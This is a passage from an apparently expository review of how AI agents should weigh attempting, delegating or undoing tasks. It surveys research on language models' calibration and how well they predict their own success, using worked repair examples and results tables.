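The theory so far assumes that computations matter only through the final decision and, as Callaway and colleagues put it, "have no external effects". An attempted repair can easily violate this assumption. The agent may overwrite a file that has no backup, or restart a server during the only hour when that is allowed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts such failures with a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can notice and discard. An early irreversible step also limits later corrections, so its harm includes whatever follows from it.

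The principle that free information never hurts no longer holds in general. Tuisov proves it for pure computations by noting that an agent can always ignore a result and choose as it would have before. The proof fails if the old choice is no longer available.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models notice this. In each of 60 short stories, a model could read some records and then travel back in time once to change what had happened, but anything it had read stayed true. In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that was probably never loaded onto its van. A model that travels back can load the head itself, unless it first checks a photo and sees the head still in the hall. Looking first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

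Thirty of the stories contained a trap of this kind. DeepSeek Flash read the trap record in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. When Zhang put a note under every record warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, these three read the trap in only 1% to 6% of runs. They could evidently work out the consequences of looking, but did not reliably do so without a reminder. Time travel is an artificial setting, but some real observations also use something up, such as a laboratory test that consumes its only sample.

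The repair example depends heavily on what the agent can do after a failed attempt. The table assumes that a free and reliable test reveals the failure, and that the stronger model's chance of success is still 0.9 afterwards. The second assumption is optimistic, because a failure suggests that the fault is hard to repair.

| After a failed attempt | Value of attempting first, at *p* = 0.6 | Attempting first beats delegating at once if *p* exceeds |
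|---|---|---|
| The agent has no second chance | 35 | 0.767 |
| Somebody repairs the damage for 50, then the agent delegates | 59 | 0.611 |
| The agent discards a working copy, then delegates | 79 | 0.125 |

With the same *p* and fee, the agent should delegate immediately in the first two cases and try the repair itself in the third. The original threshold of 0.767 applies only if the first choice is final.

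To cover all three cases, the rule has to value each step by the situation it leads to:

value of a step = expected value of the best choice available afterwards − cost of the step.

The situation includes both the state of the world and what the agent knows, as in Lin and colleagues' model of the Mars rover. When a step is pure computation, it changes only the agent's knowledge, and subtracting the value of stopping now gives the ordinary value of computation. For anything else, the agent also has to estimate whether it could undo a failure and what that would require.

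Some of this information could come with the tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from read-only calls to those with irreversible effects. Its draft labels for 536 tools put 62% in the lowest class and 21.5% in the highest. These shares are provisional, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, the review agreed with the draft on only about half, and nearly all of the changes were to a higher class.

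According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a whole file can erase a colleague's later edits. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only better tools, or a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until late, can make a step easier to undo, and that a better model cannot. A better model may still make fewer mistakes that need undoing.

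Waiting can close off options just as an irreversible action can, so an agent should sometimes act before it has finished planning. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes, but the agent needs eight to finish planning that route. Planning the taxi route takes either four minutes or eight, and the taxi may still arrive too late. If the agent must complete a plan before moving, its best chance of success is 0.25. It does better to spend four minutes planning the taxi route and, if that doesn't produce a route that works, board the train and finish planning on the way. This strategy raises the chance of success to 0.85, even though boarding the train rules out the taxi.

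Elboher and colleagues show that finding the best policy is intractable in general, but several quick approximations did well in their tests. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) builds a simplified version into a planner that can start irreversible actions before its plan is complete.

### Whether outside help needs a special justification

Under the joint rule, an agent should use outside help whenever that has the highest expected value. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) defend a stricter criterion in *Position*. In their "Theory of Agent", an agent should use an external tool, such as a search, a program or another agent, only if it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning about what it already has in context. The agent estimates its chance of success without tools, reasons internally if the estimate reaches a threshold, and uses a tool otherwise.

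The overuse that worries them is real. Zhang cites recent findings that language models run checks that cannot change their decisions and that agents call tools they do not need. The joint rule already forbids both, because such steps use resources without any benefit. The stricter criterion also forbids some useful steps. Suppose an agent can multiply two long numbers correctly 95% of the time, and a calculator is always right and uses fewer resources. If 95% counts as reliable, the agent should do the multiplication itself. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not justify their rule by savings in cost or time.

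They justify it partly by claiming that every task requires some minimum of "epistemic effort", which an agent can shift between internal reasoning and external tools but cannot eliminate. This is true by definition, since they define the minimum as the least total effort with which any policy succeeds, and it gives no reason to prefer one kind of effort to the other. They then say that the total is the same whatever the agent does, which does not follow, because a policy can use more than the minimum.

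The criterion is also hard to apply to a repair. It counts both reading a file and delegating the whole job to a stronger model as external, though reading a file is almost free and delegating costs 25. If "internal" strictly means reasoning, the agent can't repair anything by internal means alone, so the criterion permits either action. If "internal" covers all the agent's own work, including its edits and tests, a threshold of 0.767 gives the same choice between attempting and delegating as the joint rule. But that threshold would rise to 0.867 if the delegation fee fell to 10, and drop to 0.667 if the fee rose to 40. Wang and colleagues do let the threshold vary with risk tolerance and preferences about efficiency, but applying a threshold that fully accounts for stakes and prices is the same as comparing expected values.

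Wang and colleagues' more interesting argument is that if an agent always delegates tasks it could do itself, it will stop improving at them. Training usually rewards success however the agent achieves it, so an agent with a reliable tool can earn the reward with little practice at reasoning for itself. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it, and an agent might also learn by studying the helper's solution.

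If the effect is real, the joint rule can include it as an extra benefit of attempting. In the original comparison, delegating is worth 25 more than attempting, so the agent should attempt the repair only if what it would learn is worth more than 25 on later tasks. This benefit is zero for a model that is no longer trained and keeps no record of its work.

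## What a competence estimate is and how it is learned

The joint rule needs the chance of success for each option. In practice, this is a competence estimate, the estimated probability that a given agent will complete a given task correctly under stated conditions.

Changing any of the conditions can change the probability of success. The agent is a model together with its instructions and tools, so an estimate for a model that can run the tests does not apply to the same model without them. The estimate also needs a budget. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to finish a software task within 70 tool calls, and the right answer for 10 calls could be much lower. Finally, the estimate needs a definition of success and a time to check for it, because a repair may pass every test today and fail when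 customers use the program next month. If the loss of 50 comes from the customers, *p* in the formula 150*p* − 55 should be the chance that the repair works for them, not the chance that it passes the tests.

Even with all this fixed, a *p* of 0.6 can mean two things. The agent might succeed in six out of ten runs on this particular repair, or it might always succeed on six out of ten repairs that look like this one and never on the other four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that results were closer to the second case than a simple statistical model would predict. They used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in which 26 AI systems attempted 228 software tasks, usually several times each. If success depended only on a task's length and on independent luck in each run, about 60% of the sets of repeated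 runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Much of an agent's uncertainty is therefore about the task, so the agent can reduce it by investigating, and trying again will help less than *p* suggests.

### Before, during and after an attempt

An agent can estimate its competence at three different times. It needs an estimate before starting, to choose between attempting, decomposing and delegating the task; partway through, to decide whether to continue; and once it has a result, to decide whether to submit it or have someone check it. Barkan and colleagues collected all three kinds of estimate. They asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, to do the tasks. On 500 longer tasks, they asked for estimates again after every tool call and once more after the model had submitted its work.

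Advance estimates are hard to get from models that reason before they answer, because such a model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and then "predict" that it will succeed. An estimate made this way saves the agent no work. To keep models from solving the short tasks first, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for those tasks.

Confidence in an ability also differs from confidence in an answer. An agent that usually fails at timing bugs may still be right to trust one fix, because a test that used to fail has now passed a thousand times in a row. Researchers have studied confidence in answers far more than confidence in abilities. One common measure is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Because this measure requires an answer, it can help an agent decide whether to submit a repair, but not whether to attempt one.

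### Calibration and discrimination

Half the repairs in the earlier mix have a *p* of 0.9 and half have 0.3, but now the agent can instead restore last week's version, which is worth 60. An agent that always estimates 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed success rates, because six in ten of its repairs would work. But it has no discrimination, the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. It therefore always restores the old version and gets 60, whereas an agent that can tell the two kinds of repair apart averages 70.

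The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random estimates score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

AUROC ignores calibration, but the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

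The table compares three agents on the same repairs.

| Estimates for easy and hard repairs | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score | Average value of its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 | 60 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.15 | 70 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 | No | 0.81 | 0.28 | 35 |

The agent in the second row knows each repair's exact probability of success, but its AUROC is still only 0.81 because some easy repairs fail and some hard ones succeed. The agent in the third row ranks the repairs just as well but is overconfident, so it attempts all of them and does worse than the agent that cannot tell them apart. A record of past results could correct this overconfidence. If repairs rated 0.8 succeed 30% of the time, the agent can learn to treat 0.8 as 0.3. The same record would not help the agent in the first row, since it gives every repair the same number.

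AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. If the second agent received only hard repairs, it would give them all 0.3 and its AUROC would fall to 0.5, even though its knowledge had not changed. A high AUROC on a test that mixes trivial and impossible tasks may be of little use to an agent whose real tasks are all of medium difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian use a result that links the Brier score to decisions. Suppose an agent attempts a task whenever its estimate is above some threshold *q*, and receives a penalty of *q* for each failed attempt and 1 − *q* for each task it passes up but would have completed. The Brier score is twice the average of this penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the repair example, the threshold is 0.767. A failed attempt leaves the agent 115 worse off than restoring the old version, and passing up a success leaves it 35 worse off. These losses are 150 times 0.767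 and 150 times 0.233, so the penalties are proportional to the real losses. But the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. A company that uses thresholds around 0.767 for nearly all its decisions should test its estimates there, because the estimator with the best overall score may not be the best for those decisions.

### Asking the model and training it

The simplest way to get an estimate is to describe the task to the model and ask for the probability that it will succeed. This needs no data, works on the first task, and can account for details that task categories would miss. However, the model generates this number as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's success rate. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested on the short Python tasks overestimated its own success rate.

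Training can tie a competence estimate to actual results. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early demonstration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They graded a model's answers to many questions, then trained it to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it would know the answer. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated on them. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues found that prompting alone did not produce good calibration and that fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers worked better. Their estimates were for answers the model had already given.

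A related method derives the estimate from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The developer feeds the model many task descriptions, saves the activations for each, and records whether the model later succeeded. A small classifier then learns to predict success from the activations. Estimating competence on a new task takes little compute because the model only has to process the description. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally do not offer.

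Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, applied a similar idea to an agent that controls a simulated robot. They added a small network that takes as input the internal state of the agent's learned model of its surroundings and predicts how soon the agent will complete the task. The network has five outputs, one for each fifth of the time allowed. A task completed in the first fifth counts as a success on all five outputs, and a task never completed counts as a failure on all five. The outputs are in effect competence estimates for different time budgets, which an agent needs to decide how long to keep trying.

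The MUSE agent then chooses actions that raise its own predicted chance of success. This requires a more reliable predictor than choosing between tasks does, because searching for high predictions may also lead the agent to situations where the predictor is wrong.

### MetaCogAgent: combining stated confidence with a track record

An agent can also estimate its chances from its past results on similar tasks. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, combine such a track record with the model's stated confidence. Their system has three agents, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions, which specialize in reasoning, retrieval and coding. Each agent has a profile containing its success rate on each of several types of task, such as mathematics or coding. When a task arrives, the system assigns it to the agents in turn, without regard to its content, and a language model classifies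 it by type. The assigned agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and the system computes

competence estimate = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × success rate on this type of task.

In one example, the coding agent had to write a function that computes the expected value of a geometric distribution and check it against the known formula. Its stated confidence was 0.45 and its success rate in mathematics was 0.27, which gave a competence estimate of 0.38. This was below the threshold of 0.5, so the system requested estimates from the other two agents. The retrieval agent's estimate was 0.21 and the reasoning agent's was 0.72, so the reasoning agent took the task and solved it. If neither had reached 0.5, all three would have attempted the task, and a weighted vote would have decided the answer.

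The system also treats disagreement between the two inputs as a warning. When they differ by more than 0.3, it raises the threshold by a fifth of the difference. For example, a stated confidence of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.3 would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.62. The agent would still go ahead, because its estimate would be 0.66.

After each task, the system moves the agent's recorded success rate for that type of task a tenth of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success would raise a rate of 0.27 to about 0.34, and a failure would lower it to about 0.24. Older results count for less, so the rate mostly reflects the last ten or so tasks of that type. This lets the system adapt when an agent changes, but it also makes the profile noisy. If an agent's true success rate were a constant 0.5, the recorded rate would typically be off by about 0.11,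 which would often be enough to change the decision if the threshold were 0.5.

Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks that GPT-4 had generated and human annotators had checked. It solved 82.4%, compared with 65.3% for a single GPT-4 agent and 77.1% for a majority vote of all three agents. Accuracy fell to 78.1% without stated confidence and to 79.2% with fixed profiles. The system's expected calibration error was 0.087. This is the gap between the average estimate and the success rate within each group of similar estimates, averaged across groups and weighted by the number of tasks in each. The error was 0.051 on easy tasks and 0.132 on hard ones. An agent that always estimated 0.6 in the repair example would have an error of zero, so a low error alone does not show that the estimates can separate tasks the agent is likely to solve from those it is not.

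A more basic reason for caution is that some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. In one test, Wang and Shu removed delegation, so that each agent had to do whatever task it received, and accuracy was 77.3%. A baseline in which the agents take turns reached only 61.8%. As described, these systems are nearly the same, yet their accuracy differs by more than 15 points. The reported 1,382 model calls are also hard to explain, because assessing 700 tasks once and then solving them would already take 1,400. All the results come from a single run. MetaCogAgent clearly illustrates how to build an estimate from two sources, but its results are weak evidence of how much the estimate helps.

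Its decision rule is also cruder than its estimates. An agent with an estimate of 0.55 keeps the task even if a colleague's estimate would be 0.95, because it never asks the colleague for one. The threshold stays the same however serious a mistake would be.

### Competence-Aware Orchestration: learning from repeated trials

A new model has no track record, and building one takes time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* with a system that learns from the results of many other models. The system uses three steps to predict how often a given model will succeed on a given question.

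First, the new model takes a test of 48 questions, with 12 each in code, quantitative reasoning, basic mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers ordered the questions by difficulty using four reference models, from a small Llama model to GPT-5. They discarded any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, and any that all four failed. They call the grid of the new model's right and wrong answers a capability fingerprint.

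Next, the system compares the question with each of the four subjects and averages the rows of the grid, giving more weight to the subjects that the question most resembles. For example, if the question resembles algebra more than history, the model's record in mathematics gets more weight. Finally, a neural network combines this average with a numerical representation of the question and predicts a success rate.

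To train the network, the researchers ran 14 models ten times each on 192 other questions and used the share of correct answers as the target. Repeated trials give the network more to learn from than a single pass or fail, because they can distinguish a question that a model always gets right from one it got right by luck. Even with ten trials, if a model's true success rate is 0.5 and its runs are independent, the measured rate will be off by about 0.12 on average.

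On 28 questions the network had not seen in training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measured success rates, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The average error was 0.23. The predictions are informative, but an error of that size can change the agent's decision in the repair example. If the agent estimates 0.6 and is off by 0.23, the true *p* is 0.37 or 0.83. At 0.37 an attempt is worth almost nothing, while at 0.83 the agent should attempt the repair rather than pay 25 for the stronger model. The models and subjects in this test had also appeared in training, so the error could be larger for new ones.

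The researchers then used the network to decide how many agents should work on each question and which should communicate. Across six benchmarks of school and exam questions and short coding problems, the full system averaged 93.8%, against 90.1% for the best rival method. With three stronger models on a general-knowledge benchmark, it used 36% fewer tokens than that rival and raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 90.0%. That benchmark had only 153 questions, and for one of the three models the gain was a single question. Without the fingerprint, the system's token use more than doubled and its average score fell by three points, so information about which model was doing the work evidently helped it avoid unnecessary collaboration.

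However, the part of the system that assembles the team uses the network's internal representation, not the probability the network calculates from it. The system's success is therefore evidence that learning to predict competence produces useful information, but it does not show that the probabilities are accurate enough for an expected-value comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues present the prediction as a training aid, which seems right.

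### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI competence describe a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year, so a model's competence is hard to estimate from the track record of models a year older.

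A horizon can also supply a rough *p*. METR's original method fits a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily with the logarithm of the task's length. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two. For a task that takes an expert *t* hours, the curve then reduces to

*p* = 8/(8 + *t*).

A one-hour repair gets an estimate of 0.89, and a 16-hour repair gets 0.33.

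This estimate is an average over tasks of the same length, and it leaves out almost everything specific to the repair at hand. Two one-hour repairs get the same estimate even if one is routine and the other depends on obscure hardware. The high share of all-or-nothing results in METR's data suggests that such differences matter a lot. For short tasks, length is barely informative. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take thirty. They also cite work showing that human time poorly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant ones.

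The agent also has to know how long the task would take a person. METR typically had about four people attempt each of its tasks, but for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and had to use an expert's value. An agent deciding who should do a repair won't have timings from several engineers. Errors in these times also affect the horizons. According to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the slope of the curve stayed the same, the estimate for an eight-hour task in the example could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. The method also ignores how long the AI system takes, so a horizon provides no estimate of the cost of an attempt.

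A horizon is most useful as a starting point when an agent has no track record. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0.89 for one-hour repairs and gives it as much weight as ten past results. It then attempts five such repairs in a company's code, and only two succeed. Its estimate falls to (8.9 + 2)/15, or about 0.73. If a stronger model would succeed 90% of the time for a fee of 25, and the agent can't change its first choice, it should attempt a repair when its estimate is 0.89 but delegate once the estimate has fallen to 0.73.

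## How well language models predict their own success

An agent that gets *p* from its model needs a measure of how reliable the estimate is. Barkan and colleagues tested such estimates in three experiments on programming tasks. All three used GPT and Claude models, and the first two also used Llama models.

### Estimates on short tasks

In the first experiment, on the short Python tasks of the benchmark BigCodeBench, every model was overconfident even though the prompt warned that a failure would be a "very costly mistake". Most models ranked the tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance, but far from perfectly. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking, with the partial exception of the Claude models. As these became more capable, their overconfidence fell steadily and their ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve, but most of them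 still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. People may be no better at telling their successes from their failures, since Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models did this about as well as humans, or better.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), an earlier post on the same benchmark, puts a monetary value on such estimates. Suppose an agent can complete half of the contracts it is offered, and each pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. With perfect self-knowledge, it would accept only the half it can complete and average $0.50 per contract offered. An agent that trusts its own estimates should accept a contract whenever its estimated chance of success exceeds 0.5. GPT-4.1 would then accept every contract, fail half of them and earn nothing. If somebody who knew its record raised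 the threshold to 0.97, it would average about $0.10. Even with the best possible correction for overconfidence, GPT-4.1's ability to distinguish tasks it could complete from those it couldn't was worth about a fifth as much as perfect self-knowledge.

The estimates also helped only when the tasks were split fairly evenly between ones the agent could do and ones it couldn't. An agent that can do nearly every task should accept each one unless its estimate is very strong evidence of failure, and the models' estimates were not that strong. The same reasoning applies to declining tasks when nearly all of them are too hard.

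### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In the second experiment, the models made the decisions themselves. Each trial had nine contracts in a row, on the same one-dollar terms. For each contract, the model gave an estimate and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The whole history stayed in its context, and the prompt included an instruction to pay particular attention to contracts it had accepted and failed.

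Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would therefore average zero. A drawback of this design is that a model could do well just by identifying tasks that are hard for language models in general, even if it could not predict how its own abilities differ from those of other models.

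By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 0.5, although it could complete only half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. But their AUROC improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not improve at all.

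### How caution alone can raise profit

It may seem odd that a model can earn more without getting better at telling tasks apart. With these payoffs, and half of the contracts solvable,

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts the model accepts − share of unsolvable contracts it accepts).

Suppose a model gives an estimate of 0.95 to 60% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 0.8 to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65. If it accepts whenever its estimate exceeds 0.5, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it accepts only when its estimate exceeds 0.9, it earns ½ × (0.6 − 0.3), or $0.15 per contract. Its estimates and AUROC are the same in both cases, but the higher threshold falls between the two estimates, so the model accepts a larger share of the solvable contracts than of the unsolvable ones.

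A model that could not tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones would gain nothing from the same caution, because it would decline both at the same rate. This follows from the even odds and equal stakes. In the original repair example, by contrast, an agent whose true *p* is 0.3 loses an average of 10 per attempt, so it would do better to decline every repair even if it could not tell them apart.

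Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had when it made them, then looked in each group for a threshold in the model's estimates that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

The thresholds also indicate how a model weighs gains against losses, because accepting and declining should be equally attractive at the threshold. If a model that has earned nothing so far accepts only when its estimated chance of success is above 0.8, then 0.8 times the value of winning a dollar equals 0.2 times the harm of losing one, so the model treats the loss as four times as important as the gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and they chose roughly as an expected-utility maximizer with the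 same inflated estimates would. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the estimates rather than the decisions. Risk aversion also explains how Sonnet 3.5 could decline many more contracts after only a small drop in its average estimate.

"Roughly rational" is a fairly weak finding. A threshold of 0.8 might mean either that the model gives extra weight to losses or that it acts on a lower probability than the one it states, and these data cannot distinguish the two. The models also had to give their estimate immediately before their decision, which may have made the two more consistent.

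### Estimates while the work is under way

The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in an existing codebase. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and after submission.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

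The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. At first this widened the gap between the two groups, so AUROC improved. Later, confidence on the failed tasks caught up, leaving the average estimate higher than at the start and AUROC lower. A plausible explanation is that an agent sees much the same signs of progress whether it will succeed or fail. It finds the relevant file, writes a sensible-looking change and gets no error message, and the tests that determine success run only after it has submitted.

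*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence fell instead of rising. On 100 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the first agent's progress and estimated its chance of success. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate fell from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The true success rates were 27% and 35%. The falling estimates were no more useful than the Sonnet models' rising ones, because they fell about as much on successes as on failures, and slightly more on successes for Claude Opus 4.5.

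The two experiments differed in their models, tasks and prompts, and in whether the agent doing the work gave the estimate, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the trend. Operators who want to stop failing runs early should check whether changes in stated confidence predict failure on their own tasks.

Stated confidence can be much more informative at the end of a run than halfway through, at least in research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on difficult questions, most of which required long web searches. The average AUROC of stated confidence was no higher than 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to changes of direction. Confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the result if the agent is about to abandon that line. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained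 at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run.

Agents found finished software repairs much harder to judge, with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58 when Kaddour and colleagues asked them to review completed patches. An agent can often check the answer to a research question against every clue in the question, but a patch can look right and still fail in an untested case. Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models and seemed to improve discrimination for two, though with only 100 tasks the improvements could be chance.

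### Inferring self-knowledge from choices

Stated confidence is also weak evidence because a model has read a great deal of text in which people say how sure they are, so it can produce a plausible number without using any information about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by not asking for a number. In its Delegate Game, which resembles experiments where animals may opt out of a difficult test, a model gets a series of hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions from which the model can judge how good the teammate is. Delegating carries no penalty, so the model should answer only when it is more likely than the teammate to be right.

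Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. A model with some self-knowledge should delegate more of the questions it got wrong than of those it got right. It might also do so because those questions look hard to anyone, so the analysis controls for topic, answer type, human ratings of difficulty, question length and the share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models it also controls for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation (1 would be a perfect match) between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it in the game.

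Across 17 models and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Few models showed a clear effect on all four sets, although newer models tended to do better. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly each spread its probability over the possible answers when working alone. This measures uncertainty more directly than correctness does, because a model can be unsure and still happen to be right. It also predicted delegation better, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5.

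The models' metacognition is "limited" in that their choices respond to some internal sign of uncertainty, but only weakly and in some settings. They often relied at least as much on superficial features of the question. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, meaning that models delegated the kinds of question they were better at. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an earlier report on the game, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although its results on them were about average. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

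An agent deciding whether to delegate has good reason to use a question's visible difficulty, even though it makes sense to control for this in a test of introspection, so the team's score is a more relevant measure for delegation. A model that is right half the time, with a teammate who is right 60% of the time, can score 60% by always delegating, and more if it keeps the questions it is likely to get right. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's score above that of the better member working alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams scored substantially lower than their better member, so always using that member would have beaten the model's choices.

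### Newer models and harder tasks

The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, but later work has tested newer models and longer tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before the work began, from agents that could read the code but not run or change it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict its success on open problems in mathematics.

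| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Average advance estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 35% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 22% | 99% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 27% | 64% | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | 73% | 86% | – |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | 55% | 77% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 42% | 80% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 62% | 0.71 |

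Every model was overconfident, and those with a measured AUROC ranked tasks only modestly better than chance, with Gemini barely better. Errors of this size would lead to bad decisions in the repair example. With an estimate of 0.70, an agent expects to gain 50 from an attempt, but if the true *p* is 0.35, it loses 2.5 on average. With Gemini's estimate of 0.99, it expects to gain 93.5, but if the true *p* is 0.22, it loses 22 on average. It would also attempt every repair itself instead of paying 25 for the stronger model.

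GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models on the terminal tasks, partly because it succeeded 73% of the time and so could not overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. The three models' average estimates were within 9 points of each other, while their success rates differed by as much as 31, so the estimates depended much less on the model's ability than they should have. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The estimates were more accurate on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

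In the most extreme test, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the other 87, and a computer checked the proofs. Its estimates were so inflated that stating 0.5 every time would have produced a better Brier score. Letting the model choose the problems probably made this worse, because a model that picks the problems it is most optimistic about will tend to pick those it overrates. The ranking was still useful, since the model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and only five of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems, although nine successes are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

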